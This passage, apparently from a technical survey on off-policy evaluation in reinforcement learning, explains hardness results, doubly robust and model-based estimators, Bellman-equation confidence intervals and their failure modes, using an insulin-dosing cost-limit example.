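*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) uses a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step the agent can continue in its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in the upper or lower lane. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The only unknown is which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 or 3/4 depending on which lane that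 is.

The logging policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 at every step, and each lane is occupied at least a third of the time. But once the agent passes through a gate, its lane no longer depends on the first step, and the rest of the episode contains no information about the unknown. The logging policy tends to repeat its last kind of action, and it completes an episode without passing through a gate with probability (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2), where H is the horizon. The best estimator discards every episode with a gate and takes a majority vote among the rest. To be right 90% of the time, it needs 43 episodes at a horizon of 4 and 143,982 at a horizon of 24, of which only about six are informative in each case.

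Better analysis cannot reduce these numbers, because the lower bound holds even for an estimator that knows both candidate environments exactly and has unlimited computing power. Jajoo verified the main proofs in the proof checker Lean. Different data would help a great deal. Seven episodes run under the target policy would be enough at any horizon, and so would four logged episodes that included the lane after the first step.

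*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, with evidence disappearing faster as episodes get longer. In its construction, the logging policy preserves a hidden bit with probability 1/4 at each step and otherwise overwrites it, while the target policy always preserves it. With horizon H, only a fraction 4^−(H−1) of episodes retain information about the target policy's value. That value is again either 1/4 or 3/4, yet at a horizon of 10, every estimator given 50,000 episodes errs by more than 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 in one of the two candidate environments.

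Luo and colleagues also study what an operator could record to avoid this. If a sensor's error rates are known, reading it before the bit is overwritten keeps the number of episodes needed from growing exponentially. If the sensor has an unknown bias, readings taken before the overwrite do not help on their own, because the bias cannot be distinguished from the unknown bit. Adding some readings after an overwrite, when the distribution of the new bit is known, calibrates the sensor and makes the number of episodes needed independent of the horizon.

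These are worst cases, built so that one early event decides the outcome and the logging policy usually erases it. They show that an operator with long episodes has to check both the action probabilities at each step and how often the logged actions match the target policy for as long as their consequences last.

### The certification exponent

Wang replaces the worst case with a number specific to each problem, the certification exponent K*. It is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true environment to any environment in which the new policy would fail the test, with the logging policy's known action probabilities unchanged. To compute the divergence, take the ratio of an episode's probability in the true environment to its probability in the failing one, and average the logarithm of that ratio over episodes from the true environment. The divergence measures how fast the logged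 data would rule out a failing environment, so K* corresponds to the one that is hardest to rule out.

Wang proves that any sound procedure that checks the log as it grows needs at least

log(1/δ) / K*

episodes on average before it certifies a good policy. A procedure that stopped sooner would also certify too often in the hardest failing environment, because logs from there would look too similar.

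The argument also applies when failing means exceeding a cost limit instead of not improving on the logging policy. For the original dosing log, with one meal per episode and a limit of 0.06, the hardest failing environment has event rates of about 2.1% and 9.9%. K* is about 0.00045, and at δ = 0.05 the minimum is about 6,700 episodes. The constant bet described earlier took about 7,100, so a better method could save at most about 400 episodes.

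Changing the estimator can bring a procedure closer to the minimum, K*, but cannot change K* itself. This applies to per-decision weights and the corrections in the next section, which differ from plain weighting only by terms that average to zero in every environment with the known logging probabilities.

An assumption about the environment can reduce the amount of data needed by ruling out environments in which the policy would exceed the cost limit. Wang tested this on a task in which the target policy must remember a cue through several irrelevant steps. Assuming that the actions in those steps have no later effects raised the exponent by a factor of 2.4 with one such step and 13 with three. In the hardest environment that violated the assumption, the procedure that used it issued a false certificate in every run. Ignoring the previous insulin dose also reduces the data needed, but it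 can lead to a false certificate if that dose still has an effect.

Whether a certificate is possible depends on coverage, meaning how much of the target policy's behavior the log contains. If K* is zero, no amount of data is enough to certify the target. Wang generated 40 random problems in which the logging policy never took some of the target's actions. Certification was impossible in 26 of them, and in 18 of those the target was better. If K* is infinite, some episodes are impossible in every failing environment, and observing one of them is enough to certify the target at any δ. Between these extremes, when the reward comes at the end, K* is at most a modest multiple of the probability that the target could have produced the whole logged sequence of actions. This recovers both 2026 results. In Jajoo's corridor at a horizon of 24, certifying at δ = 0.05 that the target is better takes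 at least 166,000 episodes on average.

Where certification is possible, the choice of method affects how long it takes. Wang's procedure bets on the new policy's advantage and adds side bets on the logged actions, at the odds set by the logging policy. The side bets gain nothing on average but offset some of the swings in the main bet. On the memory tasks at δ = 0.001, the procedure typically stopped after 1.13 to 1.43 times the minimum number of episodes. The best betting methods that reduce each episode to one number took 1.05 to 2.65 times as long as Wang's. Older-style bounds, including the 2015 truncation bound, took 9 to 52 times as long or failed to certify. Part of that gap arises because Wang checked those bounds only each time the sample size doubled.

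Certification is sometimes practical even with long episodes. In one task too large for an exact calculation, the target policy only tilts the logging policy's choices. A simplified version of the procedure needed about 2,500 episodes when there were 5 intermediate steps and about 8,000 when there were 40.

The exponent and the procedures assume that the logging probabilities are known exactly. If the recorded probabilities are wrong, the side bets may be profitable even when the new policy exceeds the cost limit, and the procedure may certify that policy. Wang leaves estimated probabilities to future work.

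## Combining weights with a predictive model of cost

Episodes in which the behavior policy acted unlike the target policy contribute little to a weighted estimate. A predictive model of cost can use those episodes too, but it may be wrong in a way that can't be detected from the log.

### Predicting the cost directly

The direct, or model-based, estimate uses no weights. The operator fits a model that predicts the cost of each action in each situation, then averages its predictions over the actions the target policy would take. If an episode has several decisions, the model must also predict how the situation changes, and the operator simulates the target policy inside it. (A variant called fitted Q evaluation skips the simulation and fits the expected future cost itself.)

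In the single-meal dosing log, the simplest model is the observed event rate for each dose. Rates of 2% and 8% give an estimate of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.05. Its variance per episode is about 0.098, slightly below the 0.104 for weighting.

A model-based estimate can be biased when the model cannot represent the true cost. Suppose the model leaves out the dose in the harmful variant, where high doses cause events 12% of the time. It then predicts the log's overall event rate, 0.04, for every patient. The target's true cost is 0.07, but more data only brings the estimate closer to 0.04. In a simulation in *Doubly Robust Estimation and Inference for Longitudinal Win Probabilities with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), leaving one variable out of the outcome model biased the model-based estimate by about 24%. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*,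 do not trust purely model-based estimates because this bias is generally hard to quantify from data.

### Adding back the weighted error

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. Write m̂(s, a) for the predicted cost of an action and V̂(s) = Σ π(a | s) m̂(s, a) for the predicted cost of the target policy in situation s. Start from the weighted cost w × c and subtract the weighted prediction w × m̂(s, a). Under the behavior policy, the subtracted term averages exactly V̂(s), by the same cancellation that makes importance weighting unbiased. The operator can calculate V̂(s), so adding it back restores the original mean:

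V̂(s) + w × (c − m̂(s, a)).

The estimate is the average of this quantity over the log. It is unbiased if the weights are correct and the model was fitted to other data, even if the model predicts badly. With the model that ignores the dose, the prediction is 0.04 and the weighted errors average 0.03, so the estimate is 0.07, which is correct.

Jiang and Li extended this idea from single decisions to whole episodes. They noticed that per-decision weighting can run backward from the last decision, with X_t = w_t × (c_t + X_{t+1}), where w_t is the ratio for decision t alone. Each step then resembles a single-decision problem whose "cost" is c_t + X_{t+1}. The mean of that cost is the cost-to-go Q(s, a), the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. Applying the one-step correction at every decision gives

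D_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t × (c_t + D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)),

where Q̂ is the model's cost-to-go, V̂ is its average over the target's actions, and D is zero after the last decision. D_1 is the estimate for the episode. Setting Q̂ to zero everywhere recovers per-decision weighting.

Jiang and Li also show that some of the variance comes from the behavior policy's random choice of actions, and some from random costs and changes of state. A better model reduces only the part due to the choice of actions. They prove that when the state has to be the entire history, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than this one with a perfect Q̂.

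A predictive model therefore does not reduce the variance enough to certify a policy over long episodes. For a week of 20 meals, a perfect model lowers the variance from about 1,700 to about 1,300. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error falls from 0.41 events to 0.36, which is still too large to show whether the policy respects the limit. This agrees with the earlier result that such corrections leave the certification exponent unchanged.

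### What "doubly robust" promises

The name refers to logs without recorded action probabilities, where the operator has to estimate the probabilities as well as the costs. If either set of estimates converges to the truth, so does the combined estimate. Write b̂ for the assumed probabilities and m for the true mean costs. Then the bias in situation s is

Σ π(a | s) × (1 − b(a | s)/b̂(a | s)) × (m̂(s, a) − m(s, a)).

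Each term is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either error is zero. *Semiparametric Inference for Functional Difference-in-Differences* (2026) derives an identity of the same kind for studies that compare how treated and untreated groups change over time.

If the weights and the model are both somewhat wrong, the doubly robust estimate is still biased. Suppose that in the harmful variant the log records a 20% chance of a high dose when the true chance was 15%, and a model from an older trial predicts events after 8% of high doses instead of 12%. Weighting alone gives about 0.056 and the model alone gives 0.05, both under the limit of 0.06. The doubly robust estimate is 0.065, correctly above the limit. But if the true chance of a high dose had been only 5%, the estimate would fall to 0.055, and the policy would be certified given a long enough log.

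The double-robustness guarantee is also a large-sample result. *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (2026) stresses that it may fail in finite samples, and that adding a model does not fix the extreme weights that arise when some action was very unlikely. The paper recommends focusing on people for whom both actions were reasonably likely. That would change what a certificate claims, because the operator would learn little about the patients left out.

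If the logged actions were drawn with a random number generator and their correct probabilities were stored, the weights are already right and the operator does not need double robustness. Adding a predictive model may still lower the variance, which is the only benefit Jiang and Li pursue, but it can also raise it. In the original dosing example, a model that predicts a 50% chance of an event after either dose would raise the variance from 0.104 to 0.188. *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* warns that with a badly specified model the doubly robust estimate can be worse than both plain and self-normalized weighting. One remedy, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is to train the model to minimize the variance of the final estimate instead of the model's prediction error.

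### Rare costs are mostly noise

A perfect cost model reduces the variance in the dosing example only from 0.104 to 0.098, because it predicts that 8% of high doses cause an event but not which ones. Each high-dose event still adds 2.5 × 0.92 = 2.3 to the prediction, compared with 2.5 under plain weighting. The operator needs about 11,100 episodes instead of 11,600 for the empirical Bernstein bound to reach 0.06. If events were ten times rarer, a perfect model would remove only about 0.5% of the variance.

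The gain depends on how much of the cost a model can predict from the record. If the cost were the amount of insulin used, 1 unit for a standard dose and 2 for a high one, plain weighting would have a variance of about 3.1, and a perfect model would reduce it to zero. A pre-meal blood sugar reading that predicted most events would also help.

Engineers who simulate rare disasters have stronger remedies. Methods such as multilevel splitting, which *Safe Start* (2026) describes, steer the simulation toward the rare event. This can cut the required sample until it grows only with the logarithm of the event's rarity. These methods can't be applied to logged data, because it has already been collected. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) deals with real data on yes-or-no outcomes, from trials that randomize each participant many times, and notes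 that small-sample instability and extreme action probabilities are especially common in such data.

A model helps much more with the mirrored cost, which is the maximum cost minus the cost. A perfect model lowers the variance from 0.554 to 0.098, because it predicts nearly all of what an uneventful meal contributes. The doubly robust estimate of the mirrored cost always equals the maximum cost minus the doubly robust estimate of the cost, so mirroring no longer makes any difference.

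Plain mirrored values are never negative, so an operator can cap them safely without knowing the largest weight. After the correction, however, an event with a weight of 1,000 contributes about −999, which means the operator needs to know the largest weight again.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, also decided against a doubly robust estimate because of the range. Their method trains a new policy in a simulator and certifies its cost from logs of the policy already in operation. They could easily have added a cost model trained in the simulator, but if its predictions can lie anywhere between zero and the maximum cost, the corrected values can span three times the range of plain weighted costs. The minimum number of episodes their test needs depends on the larger of two terms, one for the variance and one for the range, and a good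 model shrinks only the variance term. For a single meal, the variance term is larger, and the range stays at 2.5 with a perfect model. For 20 meals without a cap on the weights, the range term is more than ten thousand times larger, so tripling the range would raise the minimum number of episodes far more than any model could lower it.

### Weighted doubly robust estimates and MAGIC

An operator who wants the best guess rather than a bound can accept some bias in exchange for less variance. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) divides the weights at each step by their sum, as in self-normalized weighting, and calls the result the weighted doubly robust estimate. The paper compares estimators by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, over 128 trials per setting. Among the estimators that use weights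 at every step, only the weighted doubly robust estimate was never far behind the best. On a small grid task where the model had a slightly wrong episode length, its error was at most a tenth of any other method's.

Two toy problems show when to trust the model. In "ModelFail", the first move determines whether the agent later receives +1 or −1, but the model treats the resulting situations as identical and so predicts that actions have no effect. The behavior policy makes the winning move 88% of the time and the target policy 12%. As data accumulated, the error of the model-based estimate stopped falling, while that of the weighted doubly robust estimate kept falling and ended up orders of magnitude lower. In "ModelWin", the model quickly becomes correct, but outcomes are random and episodes last 20 steps. Large weights magnify the remaining prediction errors, and the model alone had about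 a tenth of the error of the weighted doubly robust estimate.

MAGIC, short for "model and guided importance sampling combining", calculates a series of estimates that use weights for the first j decisions and the model for the rest, then mixes them to minimize the estimated variance plus squared bias. To estimate bias, it resamples the log, recomputes the weighted doubly robust estimate each time, and takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It treats an estimate's distance from that range as its bias, so any estimate inside the range counts as unbiased. MAGIC roughly matched the better method on each toy problem. When Thomas and Brunskill joined the two problems into one longer task, MAGIC beat both methods because it could use weights for the early steps and the model for the later ones.

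This way of judging bias deliberately underestimates it when data are scarce, because variance is then usually the bigger source of error. That is sensible when the goal is a best guess, but dangerous when checking a cost limit. In the example with lingering insulin, a model that ignores the previous dose predicts 1.0 event a week, which is below the limit of 1.2, but the true rate is 1.27. If the resampled range is wide enough to include 1.0, MAGIC treats the model as unbiased and relies on it heavily. MAGIC has been proven to converge to the right answer with unlimited data, but that proof does not bound its error on any particular log.

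### Bootstrapping with a learned model

*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) turns such estimates into approximate confidence bounds. One of its two methods resamples the log 2,000 times, fits a model to each resampled log, and simulates the target policy in every model. The 5th percentile of the results is a 95% lower bound on reward; for cost, the operator would take the 95th percentile as an upper bound. The other method instead computes a weighted doubly robust estimate from each resampled log, using a single model fitted to the whole log, and takes the same percentile.

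On mountain car and on a task with cliffs to avoid, the bounds from both methods generally approached the true value with less data than bootstrapped weights alone needed, and their error rates were near or below the permitted 5% except when data were extremely sparse. In the cliff task, a model built from the wrong kind of function gave a bound that converged to a value that was too low, which is only cautious when the bound is on reward. Hanna and colleagues warn that the method would be unsafe if such an error made the bound too high.

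Resampling cannot detect this error, because it measures how much the estimate varies from log to log, and every resampled model shares the same mistake. With the dosing model that ignores the dose, the 2,000 estimates would cluster around 0.04 and the upper bound would be about 0.043. The operator would almost always certify a policy whose true cost is 0.07, and a longer log would narrow the interval around the wrong number. Hanna and colleagues derive a bound on the model's bias, but it depends on the largest possible total reward and is too loose to use as a correction.

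Hanna and colleagues prefer the weighted doubly robust version when the quality of the model is unknown. In small logs, though, self-normalized weights bias the estimate toward the behavior policy's value. They consider this harmless for testing whether the target policy is better than the behavior policy, because the bias cannot make a worse policy appear better. But it can make a policy that exceeds a fixed cost limit appear to meet it. In the harmful variant, the behavior policy costs 0.04 and the target 0.07, so the bias lowers the target's estimated cost and can put it below the limit of 0.06. Where safety needs a strict guarantee, Hanna and colleagues recommend exact bounds on weighted returns, if there is enough data.

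### Keeping the model away from its own test

The doubly robust correction works only if the model's errors on the log are typical of its errors elsewhere. A flexible model fitted to the same episodes may have memorized them. In an extreme case, it reproduces every logged outcome and predicts no event for whichever dose the patient did not get. Its errors on the log are zero, so the correction is zero, and the dosing estimate is 0.016, half the raw event rate, instead of 0.05.

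Thomas and Brunskill tried using separate data for the model and the estimate, and using all the data for both. Sharing the data gave lower errors. They recommend it in practice, while acknowledging that it violates the assumptions of their proofs. However, their models were simple counts, which have little capacity to memorize the data, and their aim was a good estimate rather than a certificate, which requires those assumptions to hold.

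Cross-fitting uses every episode in the estimate while keeping the model separate from the episodes whose costs it predicts. The operator divides the log into, say, five parts, predicts the costs in each part with a model fitted to the other four, and averages the five resulting estimates. Jiang and Li proposed this for episodes, calling it "k-fold" estimation. Each part gives an unbiased estimate, so the average is unbiased. In the win-probability simulation, cross-fitting substantially reduced the bias from an overfitted decision tree and brought the coverage of nominal 95% intervals to between 93.9% and 95.0%.

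Those intervals rely on a normal approximation. According to *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026), cross-fitting makes the standard errors valid for flexible models only if every action is likely enough and the errors in the estimated probabilities and costs shrink fast enough. The second condition is met when the probabilities are known. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a doubly robust limit on the chance that a policy leaves someone worse off than a reference action would, but this limit too is only approximate in finite samples. Results also vary with how the data are randomly divided, so the operator should fix the division in advance rather than pick the most favorable one.

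The exact bounds require independent values, which cross-fitting alone does not provide because the episodes in one part help to fit the model that scores another. A single split does provide them, since the model is fixed before it scores the remaining episodes. But in the dosing example, the operator would give up half the log to remove about 5% of the variance, and would do better to use plain weights on the whole log. A model from an older log or a simulator avoids that loss.

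With the betting method, the operator can instead refit the model after every episode, as long as each prediction uses only earlier episodes. The mean of the next corrected value is then still the target's true cost, so the bet remains fair. The operator must also keep the predictions within fixed limits and know the largest weight, so that no episode can make the skeptic's wealth negative.

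## Confidence intervals from Bellman equations

Whole-episode weights fail on long episodes because the ratios multiply. The methods in this section instead use an equation that links the cost-to-go of each decision to that of the next.

### The Bellman equation

In the dosing variant where insulin lingers, the state is the previous dose. The table gives the event rate for each pair of doses and each pair's share of meals in the log and under the target policy.

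| Previous dose, current dose | Event rate | Share in log | Share under target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, standard | 2% | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Standard, high | 6% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| High, standard | 2% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| High, high | 16% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 6.25 |

Write Q_k(s, a) for the cost-to-go of dose a in state s with k meals left, including the current one. The Bellman equation is

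Q_k(s, a) = m(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) Q_{k−1}(s′, a′),

where m is the mean cost of the current meal, P is the chance of each next state, the sum runs over next states and actions, and Q_0 is zero.

With one meal left, the expected number of events under the target policy is 0.04 if the previous dose was standard and 0.09 if it was high. With two meals left and a standard previous dose, the expected number is 0.04 for the current meal plus 0.065 for the next (the average of 0.04 and 0.09), or 0.105 in total. Each further meal adds 0.065, so the expected total for a week of 20 meals that starts after a standard dose is 0.04 + 19 × 0.065 = 1.275 events.

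The Bellman equation contains the target policy's action probabilities but not the behavior policy's, so these methods can use logs from unknown policies. Many papers study decision problems that never end and multiply the next cost-to-go by a discount γ just below 1. With γ = 0.95, the discounted total is about 20 times the average cost per meal.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, solve the equation by repeated regression, a method they call fitted Q evaluation:

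1. Choose a class of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks, and start with any guess from it.
2. For each logged decision, add the recorded cost to the discounted cost-to-go that the current guess predicts for the next state, with the target policy choosing the next action.
3. Fit a new function from the class to these sums by least squares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average the final function over starting states.

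For the dosing log, a function with a separate value for each row of the table is enough, and each regression just averages within rows.

Le and colleagues use this estimate to train policies under cost limits. Their algorithm assigns a penalty weight to each constrained cost, learns the best policy under those weights, estimates that policy's costs with fitted Q evaluation, and raises the weight on any cost that exceeds its limit. The result is a mixture that picks one of the learned policies at random before each episode. They tested the algorithm on a grid with holes, using 5,000 logged episodes. They limited the chance of falling into a hole to 0.1, about three-quarters of the logging policy's rate. The resulting policy stayed within the limit when they ran it.

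Their guarantee for the estimate has the form

error ≤ √γ / (1 − γ)^{3/2} × [√β × (2d + ε) + a term that vanishes with more repetitions].

Here ε is sampling error, which falls roughly as 1/√n. The inherent Bellman error d measures how far a regression target can lie from the nearest function in the class. The concentration coefficient β compares the log with every state and action that any sequence of policies could reach. The assumption that β is finite is called concentrability. In the dosing log, β is at most about 25, because a policy that always gave the high dose would spend all its time in a row that makes up 4% of the log.

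The bound is too loose to certify the dosing policy. At γ = 0.95, its leading factor is about 87. With β = 25, an inherent error of only 0.001 events therefore allows the estimate to be wrong by almost 0.9 events, on a total of about 1.3. Operators need another way to measure the error to get a usable interval.

### Visit ratios from a saddle point

The last column of the table shows the ratios of state-action visits under the two policies. Weighting each logged cost by its ratio gives 0.065 events per meal, the correct long-run value. DICE ("distribution correction estimation") methods estimate these ratios without counting visits.

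Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, start from a problem with two unknown functions, the cost-to-go Q and the ratio w. For costs, it reads

min over Q, max over w ≥ 0, of (1 − γ) E[Q(s₀, a₀)] + E_log[w(s, a) × (c + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))],

where s₀ is a starting state and the target policy chooses a₀ and a′. The factor 1 − γ turns the total into an average per decision. If Q satisfies the Bellman equation, the bracket averages zero for every state and action, so the weights have no effect and the first term is the target's cost. If w is the true ratio, the terms in Q cancel and only the weighted cost remains. The solution is a saddle point, where neither a change in Q can lower the value nor a change in w raise it.

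CoinDICE gets an interval by changing how much each logged record counts. The ends of the interval are the lowest and highest values of the saddle-point problem across all weightings within a distance ξ/n of equal weights. The constant ξ comes from a chi-squared distribution and is 3.84 for a two-sided 95% interval. Computing the interval takes two optimizations, one for each end.

The coverage is exact only in the limit of infinite data, and the proof assumes the logged transitions are independent. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, but they found it conservative and tested the asymptotic one.

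The effect of restricting Q to a limited class depends on whether w is also restricted. Dai and colleagues prove that if w is unrestricted, limiting Q to combinations of chosen features can only raise the value, which is the safe direction for an upper bound on cost. Suppose Q ignores the previous dose. The problem then fixes the share of high doses at one half but not which doses came before them, and the maximum over w occurs when every high dose follows another high dose. The answer is 0.09 events per meal, so the operator refuses to certify the policy. If w also ignores the previous dose, the answer falls to 0.05, and the operator wrongly certifies it. With large state spaces, both functions are usually neural networks, so the error is no longer guaranteed to be in the safe direction.

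Tests can miss this kind of error. On a simulated robot arm, Dai and colleagues measured coverage against the median estimate of many networks trained on the logged data rather than the policy's actual value. An error shared by all the networks would not show up as missed coverage.

### Bounding cost during training

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) uses visit ratios to train a policy under a cost limit. The algorithm searches for the ratios of the best policy while penalizing departures from the logged data, and it adjusts a weight on cost as in the method of Le and colleagues. A first version compared the estimated cost with the limit, but the policies it trained often exceeded the limit.

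The final version compares an upper bound on the cost with the limit. To compute the bound, it holds the ratios fixed and searches for the reweighting of the log that maximizes the weighted cost. The reweighted log must stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the original, and the flow into each state must still match the visits to it. Holding the ratios fixed removes CoinDICE's maximization over w, which reduces the computation enough that the bound can be recomputed throughout training.

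Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the logging policy's cost was 0.11, only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit. But they set ε by hand, with larger values making the policy more cautious, so the bound has no stated error probability. It helps in training, but the finished policy still needs a certificate. In later tests reported in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025), COptiDICE's average cost was 47% to 78% above the limit in each of three groups of tasks.

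Kim and colleagues also found a fault in newer DICE algorithms, which make training more stable by ignoring the part of the gradient that passes through the next state. They prove that the resulting weights are only ratios of action probabilities, not visit ratios, so the weighted cost describes the new policy's actions in the old policy's states. In the dosing log, that cost would be 0.05 per meal instead of 0.065, even though the previous dose is in the state. Kim and colleagues recover the missing state ratio with a second optimization, which cut the error in estimated reward from about 112 to 9 on one simulated walking task.

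### Keeping every function that fits

In *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) keep all the cost-to-go functions in a class that are consistent with the log, instead of picking one, and report the largest and smallest costs these functions give.

A candidate Q can be tested using its Bellman residuals. The residual for each record is c + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), averaged over the target policy's choice of a′. For the true Q, the residuals average zero for every state and action, but individual residuals are noisy, so squaring them would count the noise as error. The kernel Bellman loss instead multiplies the residuals of two different records, weights the product by how similar their states and actions are, and averages over pairs. Independent noise cancels in this average, and the expected loss is zero only for the true Q.

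A concentration inequality gives a threshold λ such that the true function's loss on the log exceeds λ with probability at most δ. The upper bound is the largest cost of any function in the class whose loss is at most λ. If the class contains the true function, this bound is at least the true cost with probability at least 1 − δ, at every sample size. The inequality has to hold only for the true function, so a larger class does not require a larger threshold.

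The drawback is that the intervals are wide. In the original single-meal dosing log, with similarity 1 for equal doses and 0 otherwise, the threshold is about 0.039 and the upper bound is about 0.55 events per meal, compared with 0.061 from empirical Bernstein on the same 10,000 episodes. Because the loss measures squared error and the threshold shrinks as 1/√n, the margin shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size.

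A smaller function class gives a narrower interval. Feng and colleagues got narrower intervals on two control tasks by using fewer features, but they warn that this makes the class more likely to exclude the true function.

### Resampling episodes or simulating new ones

Another way to get an interval is to rerun fitted Q evaluation on resampled logs and measure how much the estimate varies. In a test in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021), resampling whole episodes gave an error distribution close to the true one. Resampling individual decisions gave a badly distorted one, because decisions within an episode depend on one another.

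Hao and colleagues prove that for linear functions the resulting interval reaches its stated coverage as the log grows, and that no unbiased estimator has a lower limiting variance than fitted Q evaluation. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) extends the consistency result to differentiable function classes. The intervals are too narrow in small logs, and Hao and colleagues advise using the method only with more than 50 episodes.

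Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, simulate new logs instead. They count transitions to build a model of the environment, run the behavior policy in the model to generate complete episodes, and re-estimate the target policy's value from each simulated log. The method can also use fragments of episodes. The table gives the coverage and average width of nominal 95% intervals when the target and behavior policies differ. The two tasks are a small problem whose transition probabilities vary over time and one in which an agent walks beside a cliff.

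| Task and number of episodes | Resampled episodes | Resampled transitions | Simulated episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying, 50 | 91%, 2.98 | 93%, 3.29 | 89%, 2.13 |
| Time-varying, 100 | 92%, 1.53 | 93%, 1.77 | 93%, 1.36 |
| Time-varying, 1,000 | 95%, 0.39 | 94%, 0.39 | 95%, 0.39 |
| Cliff, 50 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 | 72%, 687 |
| Cliff, 200 | 94%, 5.56 | 90%, 5.54 | 88%, 5.57 |
| Cliff, 1,000 | 94%, 2.47 | 95%, 2.52 | 94%, 2.50 |

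Each coverage figure comes from 100 repetitions, so differences of two or three points mean little. Wang and colleagues conclude that simulation consistently beats resampling episodes in small off-policy samples. The interval widths on the time-varying task support this, but the results on the cliff task do not. With 50 episodes, the simulated intervals missed the true value 28% of the time instead of 5%, and they were too wide to be useful. For a certificate, resampling whole episodes is the better choice unless the log is large, in which case the methods agree.

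### Realizability, completeness and coverage

All these methods need the true cost-to-go function to lie in or near the chosen class. This premise, called realizability, is in addition to the eight listed earlier. Fitted Q evaluation needs a stronger premise, called completeness, which requires that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Otherwise, the regressions have targets that no function in the class can match, and the errors can build up.

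To see the difference, suppose a class has one coefficient θ and predicts a cost-to-go of θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2. Both states lead to state 2 and neither has any cost, so θ = 0 is exactly right and the class is realizable. With γ = 0.95, the regression target is 1.9θ in both states, which the class cannot represent unless θ is zero. If the log contains both states equally often, each regression multiplies θ by 1.14. An initial error is nearly 14 times as large after 20 regressions and keeps growing.

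An older algorithm, LSTDQ, avoids the repetition by solving directly for the coefficients that make the Bellman residuals average zero when multiplied by each feature. In this example the equation is (2.5 − 3γ)θ = 0, which gives the correct answer at γ = 0.95. But at γ = 5/6 the equation becomes 0 × θ = 0, so no amount of data can determine θ.

This is puzzling if coverage means that the log visits the states the target would visit, because here it visits both of them often. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, resolve the puzzle with a different measure, feature-dynamics coverage. With a single feature it is

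C = (1 − γ)² φ₀² Σ / A²,

where φ₀ is the average feature at the start under the target policy, Σ is the mean squared feature in the log, and A is the number multiplying θ in the equation. (With more features, Σ and A become matrices.) They prove that, apart from terms that vanish faster, the error of LSTDQ is at most proportional to √(C log(1/δ)/n). In the example C is about 0.05 at γ = 0.95 and infinite at γ = 5/6. If the class is also complete, C reduces to the standard measure, which asks only whether the target's average feature lies within the range of features in the log. With a separate value for each row of the dosing table, that measure is about 2.4 in the long run, the mean squared visit ratio.

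An operator can estimate C, since Σ and A are averages over the log. Realizability is harder to check.

### A narrow interval around the wrong cost

Suppose the operator knows that insulin lingers and includes the previous dose in a linear model. The predicted cost-to-go is a constant, plus one coefficient if the previous dose was high and another if the current dose is high. This model assumes that the two effects add, but the real danger comes from two high doses in a row. The fitted model predicts an event after about 10% of such pairs, while the true rate is 16%, because these pairs make up only 4% of the log and the regression mostly fits the other rows.

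With 10,000 logged weeks, fitted Q evaluation gives an estimate of about 1.10 events a week, with a standard error of 0.017. The 95% upper bound is about 1.13, well below the limit of 1.2, but the true rate is 1.275. As before, resampling cannot reveal the error, so the operator would certify this policy on almost every log.

Adding one coefficient, for a high dose that follows another high dose, expands the class to include the true function. The estimate then centers on 1.275, the standard error rises only to 0.022, and the operator almost never certifies the policy.

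In this example, the operator could have found the mistake by comparing predicted and observed event rates in each row, since the log contains nearly 8,000 pairs of high doses. This check works because the same state recurs thousands of times. If the state includes continuous measurements such as blood sugar and heart rate, each state may occur only once, and a large residual could be noise or a fault in the model. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the inherent Bellman error generally cannot be estimated, and their guarantee for trained policies assumes that it is zero.

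## Average cost, tail risk and the cost of one episode

The earlier sections bound only the average cost C(π). In the dosing example with 20 independent meals a week, the target policy meets the limit on average, yet about 7.5% of its weeks have three or more events. The operator might also want a limit on how bad the worst weeks are, or a range for the number of events one patient will have next week, and a bound on the average provides neither.

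Two common measures of bad episodes are the quantile and the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The 95% quantile is the smallest cost that at least 95% of episodes stay at or below. The corresponding CVaR is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. Unlike the quantile, it depends on how costly those episodes are.

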